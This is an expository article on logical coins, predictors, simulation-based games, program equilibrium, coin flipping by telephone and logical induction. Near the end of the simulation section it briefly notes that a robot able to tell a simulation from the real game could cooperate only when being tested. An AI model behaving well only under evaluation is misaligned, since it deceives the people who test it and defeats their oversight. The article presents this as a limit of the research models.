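| Follows a coin that the predictor foresees | −1 | Any coin |

If the agent's copy of the predictor is out of date and predicts correctly in a fraction c of the rounds, doing the opposite of what it predicts earns 2c − 1 on average. This is better than tossing a coin the predictor can't foresee whenever c is above one half. But an opponent who knows the agent has the old version can run the agent, see which side it will show, and win every round.

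When an agent's copied predictions start to fail, Scriven advises the agent to work out what is missing or switch to random choices. Scriven also suggests that a predictor with secret information about the agent save it for a round with a very large stake, because the agent will notice and adapt once the predictor uses it.

A logical coin also requires the agent to do a computation that the predictor can't finish in time. An agent that can do this and knows the predictor's program will often do better by running that program, which earns 1 per round instead of 0.

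The coin is better than out-computing the predictor if the predictor has many machines. Suppose the predictor runs for an hour on a thousand computers, each as fast as the agent's single one. Reproducing that work could take the agent a thousand hours. But the predictor can't finish a chain of hashes that takes the agent two hours, because extra machines don't speed up the computation.

### Agent simulates predictor

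In Newcomb's problem, being able to simulate the predictor can cost the agent $999,000. Gary Drescher proposed "Agent simulates predictor" in April 2010, crediting Wei Dai and others with earlier examples based on the prisoner's dilemma. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor and knows its program. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow a short argument about what the agent will do.

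The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent two-boxes. This argument is short enough for the predictor to follow, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the closed box empty. The agent therefore gets $1,000.

A weaker agent can't work out what is in the box, only that the predictor will foresee its choice, so it one-boxes. That argument is also short, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.

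Vladimir Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) introduced a formal version in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent can search proofs long enough to contain a full record of the predictor's run. The predictor can search only short proofs, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that one-boxing pays more, so without this axiom the predictor couldn't rule out that the agent would one-box.

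Greater predictive power can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game in which a human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the machine can predict human choices perfectly and will write the best reply, so the human writes 9 and the machine writes 1.

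Readers of Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compared this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A car with a rock on the accelerator beats any driver who would rather swerve than crash. Because the machine can predict the human's choice, the human in effect moves first. One reader noted that the human would do just as well against an ordinary opponent by openly writing 9 and leaving the room.

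### Agents that must not predict themselves

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can also go wrong by learning its own decision too early. Suppose it looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this amount" and takes the action with the highest amount. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent is going to two-box, "if I one-box, I get $0" is true, even in an ordinary Newcomb's problem where one-boxing would pay $1,000,000. If the agent proved this statement first, along with the correct statement that two-boxing gets it $1,000, it would two-box, which would make the $0 statement true.

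*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) uses the diagonal argument to prevent this. For a limited number of steps, the agent searches for a proof of what it will do, and it acts against any prediction it finds. If it proves that it won't one-box, it immediately one-boxes, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A sound proof system never proves anything false, so the agent can't find such a proof within the limit and never has to act on the rule.

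The length limit has to be high enough to rule out the misleading proofs. Suppose the correct payoffs, $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, each have a proof of at most L symbols. If another proof of at most L symbols showed that one-boxing pays $0, the agent could combine it with the correct proof for one-boxing. One-boxing would then imply two different payoffs, so the agent could prove in slightly more than 2L symbols that it won't one-box. If the agent checks proofs up to that length, it would find this one and one-box, which would make a proved statement false. The misleading proof therefore can't exist. With L = 10,000, the check has to cover proofs slightly longer than 20,000 symbols.

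A reader objected that the limit is part of the agent's program, so raising it might also lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov replied that L doesn't change in this example, but agreed that it could in others. *A model of UDT without proof limits* discusses a later approach in which the agent doesn't need to know L in advance. The agent takes the first payoff argument it finds and uses the diagonal method to rule out rivals with proofs of similar length.

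The rule stops the agent from proving "I will one-box," but the agent can still prove "if I one-box, the predictor will expect me to." It needs conditional statements like this to see any advantage in one-boxing.

### Proposed cures

Nesov suggests using the same method in Agent simulates predictor to keep the agent from learning the prediction too early. The predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent adds a rule that it will two-box if it proves, within a small number of steps, that the predictor predicted one-boxing. If both proof systems are sound, the agent can't find such a proof within that limit. It may still find a short proof that one-boxing would lead to a full box, in which case it one-boxes at once. Since the decision takes few steps, the predictor may be able to follow it.

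Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't just expect two-boxing. Wei Dai objected that an agent with enough computing power would find out the prediction by running the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent decides before it has had time to do so. Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that the method wasn't a complete decision procedure. One open problem Nesov listed was to prove that the agent and predictor would both settle on one-boxing.

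Another proposal builds on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned a fact, even after learning it. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent compares plans that assign an action to every possible observation, chooses the best plan, and then takes the action that plan assigns to what it has seen. In Agent simulates predictor, though, the agent learns the prediction by calculating, so it would have to choose a plan before doing that calculation.

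*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) proposes choosing the plan early in the agent's reasoning, but leaves open how early. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are too chaotic to identify a good plan, and if it waits too long, it already knows what is in the box.

### Is the problem fair?

Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* applies Yudkowsky and Soares's standard that a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor reacts only to the decision it foresees, whereas a problem that punishes everyone who doesn't choose by alphabetical order is unfair. Agent simulates predictor appears to fail the test, because an agent that one-boxes after a short argument gets $1,000,000, but one that one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow may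 find the box empty.

In one reply to Leong, the agent faces a long series of such problems, and the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. Eventually the predictor learns the agent's policy, whatever program produced it, so only the policy affects the payoff. This makes the series fair in the long run, but doesn't help an agent that faces the problem only once.

Readers of Slepnev's post raised other objections. One said that the predictor's extra axiom gives it an unfair advantage, because the agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor without making both systems inconsistent. Another argued that the problem contradicts itself, because it assumes both that the prediction depends on the agent's choice and that the agent can treat the prediction as fixed. But the outcome is consistent, since the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes.

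Leong's doubt is reasonable if the aim is to compare decision theories on equal terms. But that standard would also exclude many problems in which a logical coin is useful, because such a coin works only when the agent decides by a calculation that the predictor can't finish in time.

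## When one program can run another

Death and the predictor in Newcomb's problem always predict, but a customer or rival who could run an agent's program must first decide whether running it is worth the effort. The program's owner can guess how often they will run it. When both sides have this choice, the owner may do better with a coin the simulator can compute.

### Seeing the action or only the odds

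*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Bob sends a robot to play for him against Alice. Alice can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to simulate the robot before she chooses. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the robot will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In either case, Alice then makes her best reply, breaking ties in Bob's favour.

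Their example is rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the robot plays each move with probability one third, using its own random number generator. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her win. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the move and wins every time. Bob could instead pick at random among a rock robot, a paper robot and a scissors robot. Either kind of simulation then reveals the move, because Alice examines the robot after Bob has picked it.

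The robot's coin determines what Alice can learn by running a copy of the robot. If the robot follows the hash of a public phrase, or a stored seed that she can copy, the copy shows her the action. If it tosses a physical coin, her copy makes a separate toss, so she can learn only the odds. If it uses a long chain of hashes, she sees the action if her computer can finish the chain before she has to choose. Otherwise she can cut the chain out of her copy and run the rest of the program once for each result the chain might give. For a one-bit coin, two runs give her the odds.

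The model assumes she learns the odds exactly. If she could only run a robot with a physical coin and count the results, her estimate would typically still be off by a few tenths of a percentage point after 10,000 runs. Kovařík and colleagues leave that kind of sampling to future work.

### A loan to a robot

In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. Alice can walk out or trust the robot, which can then cooperate by splitting the profit or defect by stealing the money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

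| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. In a second version of the game, Alice can simulate the robot for 2.

The first case is pure-strategy simulation. Always simulating a robot that always cooperates is not an equilibrium, because Alice could save the 2 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bob would send a robot that defects. In equilibrium, both mix. If the robot defects with probability d, blind trust is worth 20 − 120d to Alice. Simulating is worth 20(1 − d) − 2, because she walks out if the robot would defect. The two are equal when d = 0.02. A cooperating robot earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates, while a defecting one earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and nothing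 if she simulates. He is therefore indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in five and simulates otherwise. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob 20.

If simulation costs c instead of 2, the robot defects with probability c/100, so it defects less often as simulation gets cheaper. Alice still simulates four times in five, because her rate of checking has to keep Bob indifferent and Bob doesn't pay for the simulation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that this pattern holds for every such game, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes its form.

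They also prove that cheap pure-strategy simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games. These are games where both players would gain, compared with any existing equilibrium, if Bob could openly bind himself to one action. (The proof sets aside games in which Alice has tied best replies that matter to Bob.)

### How a better coin destroys the trust

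Mixed-strategy simulation ruins the deal. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If it can toss a coin that Alice can't foresee, he does better with a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, since she will still trust it after simulating. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability r is worth

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100

to Alice, which stays above zero until r falls to 100/120, or about 83.3%. She would need 85% to earn back the cost of simulating too, but by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent that money. At 83.3%, Bob averages 33.3 whenever she trusts, so he has no reason to send a more honest robot.

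Alice can foresee this. If she simulates an 83.3% robot, trusting it gains her nothing on average, and if she simulates a worse one, she walks out. Either way, simulating loses her 2. She therefore never simulates, which leaves Bob free to send a robot that always defects. In the only equilibrium, she walks out, as she did without simulation.

Alice does better if she can partly trust the robot. She might register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, without the robot knowing.

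| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Partial trust is worth 10r − 25(1 − r) = 35r − 25, which is more than full trust when r is below 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper prints 88.3%). Bob now has a reason not to go lower, because he averages 29.4 from full trust at 88.2%, but below that Alice switches to partial trust and he gets at most about 14.3.

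At that threshold, both levels of trust are worth about 5.9 to Alice, so simulation can recoup its cost. In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, or about 31%, and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. She is indifferent between the two because simulating costs 2 and saves her a loss of 25 in 8% of cases. Alice's average payoff is 3.4 and Bob's is 17.2.

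With pure-strategy simulation, the equilibrium of the first trust game carries over to this one, because Alice gains nothing by choosing partial trust. The table gives the payoffs in the equilibria above. Walking out on a robot that defects remains an equilibrium in every case, so simulation makes the better outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them.

| | No simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation | Pure-strategy simulation |
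|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 |
| Partial-trust game | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 | 17.6, 20 |

Bob should therefore prefer a coin that Alice can compute. He can earn 20 if his robot can act only on a public hash that she can compute, but at most 17.2 if it can use a quantum event. In the simple trust game, a robot that can use a quantum event earns him nothing.

Bob can't solve this by promising not to use the quantum event, because once Alice believed him, he would gain by sending the 83.3% robot. Alice has to know that the robot has no such coin before she decides whether to simulate it. Bob could, for instance, publish a hardware design without a noise source and let her copy the robot's memory so that he can't hide a seed in it.

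In a zero-sum game, Bob has the opposite preference. Kovařík and colleagues showed in 2023 that simulation never benefits the simulated player in such games. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives this as the usual reason trading firms don't reveal how their programs work.

### When simulation helps

The collapse of the simple trust game is one case of a general theorem. Mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both. The robot can respond as harshly as possible to every move but one, and offer Alice just enough on that one to keep her from refusing. She then gets no more than she could have secured without simulating, so she won't give up any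 payoff to simulate. This is why the robot in the partial-trust game must not know how far Alice trusts it.

In general, partial trust helps under two conditions. First, some lower level of trust must have a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. In the example, the ratios are 10/25 for partial trust and 20/100 for full trust. Second, Bob's payoff from full trust and cooperation must be high enough that he doesn't prefer less trust and more stealing.

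Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for games where the players must first coordinate on one of several deals and then face a question of trust. In their example, a player who stays out gets 1, and Alice gets 9 or 10 if they agree on a deal and she then walks out of it. Bob can lower his cooperation rate only until trusting him is worth no more to her than walking out. She still does better than by staying out, and she has a reason to simulate because she wants to know which deal the robot will choose. The theorem requires that the two players have different favourite deals and that Bob loses heavily if Alice walks out of one.

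Unpredictable randomness also helps when Bob has something to protect. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob can start a business worth 100 to each. Bob puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and he with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her. There are 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 passwords, so she won't guess. But with pure-strategy simulation she would see the password, and Bob would refuse to start the business because he expects this. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that every password is equally likely. By adding a password to the partial-trust game, Kovařík and colleagues build a game where mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off and pure-strategy simulation doesn't.

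A robot may therefore need two coins: a public hash for deciding whether to cooperate and a physical coin for choosing passwords. Its design would have to keep the physical coin from affecting whether it cooperates, or Alice could again learn only the odds that it would.

Simulation can also hurt the simulator. The 2023 paper gives this small game, again with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
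|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation he plays left, she plays down, and she gets 2. If he is sure that she will simulate his robot, he sends one that plays right. Her best reply is up, so he gets 2 instead of 1 and she gets 1 instead of 2. Bob benefits from being predicted, like the human who writes 9 against a perfect predictor.

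No simple test shows whether simulation will help. Deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium better for both players than every existing one is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. The same question is also hard in general for pure-strategy simulation. But if the payoffs contain no coincidences and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, a computer can find every equilibrium under pure-strategy simulation in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

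All these results assume that the robot can't tell a simulation from the real meeting, and that the program Alice simulates is the one she will deal with. If either assumption fails, Bob can send a robot that cooperates only when Alice is testing it.

### Programs that read each other

So far only Alice could simulate. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which every player submits a program, and each program can read all the others before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one.

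The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can keep 1 (defect) or give the other player 3 (cooperate). A player always gets 1 more by defecting, so two players who each choose an action both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3, and a player who submits something else against it gets at most 1.

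Tennenholtz extends this to every game with a finite number of actions. Such programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to punish it.

The weakness is that two people who write the program separately will probably not write the same text. Oesterheld tells Filan that one extra space is enough to make both programs defect. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that two such programs cooperate with each other, but Oesterheld doubts that one could prove much about most programs in practice.

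A seemingly simpler approach is for a program to run its opponent, with the program's own text as input, and copy the result, but if both players submit such a program, each run starts another and neither ever stops. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a biased coin. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against itself and copies what the opponent does.

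Let ε be 5%. When the program meets itself, each copy starts another until one of them cooperates outright, which takes 20 copies on average. Every copy above that one then cooperates too. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability c, the program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c. The opponent therefore earns

(1 − c) + 3(0.05 + 0.95c) = 1.15 + 1.85c,

which is highest at c = 1. The other player does best by submitting a program that cooperates, and where it puts its spaces makes no difference.

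This program needs a new coin flip in each copy, so a logical coin with a fixed input would not work. Every copy would compute the same hash and get the same answer. If the answer were "simulate", no copy would ever stop. If it were "cooperate", the program would cooperate with everyone, and an opponent that had computed the hash could defect and collect 4.

Adding the depth of the simulation to the hash would give each copy a different coin, but would also let the opponent detect when it was being simulated. The opponent could then cooperate at every depth except the top one, where the action counts.

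Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) found a way around this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* while extending the idea to more players. Oesterheld's program can't simply run two opponents instead of one, because at ε = 5% each copy would start 1.9 new runs on average, and the whole process would have about a 5.3% chance (0.05/0.95) of ever stopping.

In their design, each program receives a random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. If the count is T, it runs all the programs on the same sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T. Each of these runs has a lower count, so the process must end. Nothing in a program's input shows whether an earlier run has already removed numbers from the sequence, so the program can't determine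 whether it is in a simulation. The same runs come up repeatedly, so the programs must store the results to keep the running time down.

A chain of hashes could supply the sequence. To remove the first number, a program would pass on the next hash in the chain. Since nobody can run a good hash function backwards, the receiving program couldn't tell where the chain had started. The players would have to write their programs without knowing the starting phrase, or a program could recognise it and behave differently in the real game.

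### Three pirates and two lawyers

Cooper and colleagues show that it matters whether all the programs share one sequence or each gets its own. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. Up to two pirates can defect and take 14 pieces each, which leaves nothing for the rest. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

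To punish a defector this way, the other two pirates must both hire a lawyer in the same game. Suppose each program has a private sequence of numbers, and the first pirate's program defects if a number far along its sequence is below ¾. The other two programs test it by running it on their own sequences. A program that repeats the test uses the same number each time, so it gets the same answer. Each of the other pirates therefore catches the first with probability at most ¾, independently of the other.

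Both hire a lawyer with probability 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he doesn't, an average of 13. Overall he averages

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than his fair share. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66.

With a shared sequence, the other two programs' simulations show the first pirate's program defecting in exactly the games where it will defect. Ignoring the small chance ε that everyone acts without simulating, he gets 9 when he defects and 10 when he doesn't, averaging 9.25. He can't avoid this by switching to a private coin, because Cooper and colleagues' programs detect and punish its use.

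They prove that with shared randomness, programs like these can sustain any average payoffs that players with a common coin could reach, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Without shared randomness, and under a mild condition on when the programs halt, programs that only run one another cannot sustain the even split among the pirates. Private coins are enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one from each player's action, because a punishment then works even if only one player carries it out.

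### A public hash as a shared coin

A shared coin can also settle a conflict in which each side prefers a different outcome but both lose if they fail to agree. Suppose two companies' programs must each choose one of two technical standards.

| | Second program picks A | Second program picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First program picks A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First program picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Agreeing on A and agreeing on B are both equilibria, but each favours a different company. In the only other equilibrium, each program picks its own favourite with probability ¾. They then agree in 3/8 of cases and average 0.75 each, less than either would get by accepting the other's favourite. Even if the programs could commit to other odds, private coins could give them equal payoffs of at most 1 each.

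If both programs hash the same public text and pick A when the last bit is 0 and B when it is 1, they always agree. Before anyone computes the hash, each program has an expected payoff of 2. Once the bit is known, the program that prefers the other option gets 1 by following the bit and 0 by deviating, so it has no incentive to deviate.

This coin is a single hash of public text. It gives no protection in matching pennies, but here the players gain from being able to compute each other's choice. The coin needs to be uncertain only when they agree to use it. A company that has already computed the bit knows who will win, and if it also writes the text, it can reword the text until the hash makes it the winner.

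Without a shared coin, simulation favours the company being simulated. If one company always simulates the other's program before choosing, the other can send a program that always picks the option the sender prefers. Kovařík and colleagues noted in 2023 that in games of this kind, subsidising simulation removes the equilibrium that the simulator likes best.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

The companies still need a text that neither controls. If each supplied half of it, whoever went second could try different halves until the hash gave the result it wanted. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) solved this problem for a different Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, the record of their conversation must uniquely determine the winner.

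The simplest version uses a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output.

1. Alice picks a random whole number x and sends Bob f(x).
2. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd.
3. Alice sends x, and Bob checks that it gives the f(x) he received.

Bob wins if he guessed correctly. He can't work out x from f(x), and Alice can't change x after hearing his guess, because no other number gives the same f(x). If either of them chooses at random, the result is fair whatever the other does.

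This version needs a function that hides both x and whether x is even. Blum warned that such functions might not exist, so he built another version from squaring. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. She picks x and sends back the remainder of x<sup>2</sup> after division by n. Four numbers below n have squares that leave this remainder. Anyone can quickly compute a label for each of them, called the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 for two of the numbers and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the label of Alice's x.

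Take n = 77 = 7 × 11 and suppose Alice picks 9. Its square, 81, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, so she sends 4. The numbers whose squares leave 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The labels of 9 and 68 are +1, and the labels of 2 and 75 are −1. Bob knows the primes and can find all four numbers, but he can't tell which one Alice picked, so he has to guess. If he guesses +1, Alice would like to claim that she picked 2. But 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11, so anyone who knew both 2 and 9 could factor 77. If the primes are large enough, Alice can't factor n, so she can't find a number with the other label.

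Bob could cheat by choosing primes for which all four numbers have the same label. To guard against this, Blum has him send 80 squares. Alice asks for a label at random for each, and Bob must produce a number with that label. A bad n has a 1 in 2<sup>80</sup> chance of passing all 80 tests. Blum proposed primes of 80 digits and expected that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor their product within five years, though it would be much too short to be secure today.

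Alice learns the result before Bob does, so she could hang up if she lost. If Bob then tossed a coin to settle the matter, she would win three times in four. Blum proposes that both sign their messages and that a judge force them to finish.

Alice can also wait before revealing x. Until then she has a random bit that Bob doesn't know, and she can later prove that she didn't choose it. Bob's robot could use such a bit in a game with a simulator, for instance to show afterwards that it kept to its advertised odds.

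Both parties need a source of true randomness, and Alice must keep x private until Bob has guessed. If Bob could copy her program with x in its memory, he would win every toss. But two programs need this privacy only briefly, because they can toss 128 coins, publish the results, and use them as the starting phrase for a chain of hashes that both can compute.

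## When a fixed digit deserves a probability of one half

Before anyone hashes the public text, the two companies' programs each calculate an expected payoff of 2, which is correct only if both results have a probability of one half. Standard probability theory doesn't allow one half here, because it gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1.

### Savage's puzzle

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967, using the digits of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, someone who has to bet on a remote digit must compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. Most people would skip the computation and treat a remote binary digit like a fair coin.

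Probability theory forbids assigning one half to a fixed digit, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. In formal logic, every statement implies every provable one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit. Ian Hacking and others proposed applying the requirement only to implications the reasoner has proved. This would allow a probability of one half for a binary digit, but it would also allow 3%.

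No computer could follow the theory across the whole of arithmetic either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the function only has to give provable statements a probability of 1, a formula can define it, but still no program can compute it.

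The usual argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives a probability of one half to a digit of pi being odd can be exploited in this way, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can sell it the losing side at even odds. But the bookmaker has to compute the digit first, so Garrabrant and colleagues require an agent to be safe only from bookmakers with limited computing power.

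### A market in mathematical sentences

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. Every day a slow process publishes more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. On day n, a trader may spend at most some fixed power of n in time choosing its orders.

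Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day for as long as the market lasts. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not, counting as possible any result under a combination of truth values that the published theorems still allow. They define a logical inductor as a computable series of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit, and they prove that one exists by constructing a program that produces it.

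A trader can also make money without knowing which sentence is true. If at least one of two sentences must be true, and their shares are priced at 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and pay at least $10. In a logical inductor, the prices of the ten possible values of a remote decimal digit therefore come to total about $1 long before anyone knows the digit.

A sentence can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. No price seems right for it, because traders would want to buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. Scriven's contrapredictive person thwarts a predictor in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, so the market can settle on a price.

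### Digits that no trader can predict

The main example of an unpredictable series in "Logical Induction" uses the Ackermann function, whose values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61. The value for n = 4 has too many digits to write down. Each value picks out a decimal place of pi, and on day n the market prices the claim that the digit at the nth of these places is a 7. The claim is short, but checking it takes far longer than a trader has.

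A series of such claims is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to the reasoner, if no trader could pick out an endless selection of them that is true more or less often than p. Formally, a selection gives the ith claim a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. Let t<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then, as n grows,

(w<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>)

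must approach p for every set of weights that a program can compute in polynomial time. The weights may also depend, gradually, on the market's prices.

Unlike the cryptographers' definition, this one works for a coin without a seed. This is because it averages over an infinite series of fixed facts, and no finite program can have all of an unpredictable series built into it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the series is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth claim on day n converges to p. Suppose p is 10% and the price is below 9 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy on exactly those days. The definition of pseudorandomness covers this way of selecting days, so a tenth of the shares pay $1 and the trader gains more than a cent per share on average. If the trader also limits its stake in unsettled claims, its losses are bounded and it exploits the market, which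 is impossible. Prices that stay above 11 cents fail in the same way, because a trader can sell. A logical inductor therefore learns to give a 7 a probability of about 10% at very remote positions, if the digits there are unpredictable. Each individual price eventually moves to 0 or $1, once the reasoner has had time to work out that digit.

If a program can compute the answers in polynomial time, the prices converge to the answers instead. So the nth digit of pi does not work as a coin on day n, because a trader has time to calculate it.

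A probability of one half for each toss doesn't make the tosses independent. In another example, the parity of one remote digit decides whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false, and each block is ten times as long as the last. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should still give each claim a probability of about one half. But if a block of a billion claims turns out to be true, the reasoner's forecasts will look badly calibrated for a long time. An agent that used one hash bit for a thousand rounds of matching pennies would have a similar problem, because an opponent would know its choice in every round after the first.

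### Learning which bets to take

Oesterheld and colleagues turn Savage's puzzle into a choice between 0.6 for certain and a payoff equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory recommends computing the digit and taking it if it is 1. An agent that can't do so, and can't guess the digit better than chance, should take the 0.6. If it could compute the digit, it would get 1 with probability one half and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.8, so the computation would be worth up to 0.2. Savage found that the theory leaves out the effort such thinking takes.

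A boundedly rational inductive agent faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.

The agent must also test hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by taking the option it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. This applies to every hypothesis that runs within a chosen time limit.

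An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction among its hypotheses in each round. It follows the highest bidder's recommendation, subtracts the reward that hypothesis predicted from its balance, and adds the reward actually received. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

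Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known amount x, which may change from round to round, or the 2<sup>t</sup>th binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. Taking x always yields x, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only a finite number of times, and from some round on must estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so it must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same is true of any other promise below one half.

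The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and ½. Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires almost always taking the digit when x is below ½ and the known amount when x is above ½.

The general result needs a definition of randomness with a time limit. A series of payoffs is random with given means if no rule that runs within the limit can choose in advance an infinite set of rounds on which the average payoff differs from the average of the means. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's payoffs are random in this sense in the rounds when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The theorem requires the agent to run within the same time limit, so the payoffs have to be random relative to the agent's own computing power. This definition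 of randomness is fairly weak, and they also prove a similar theorem using Claus-Peter Schnorr's definition.

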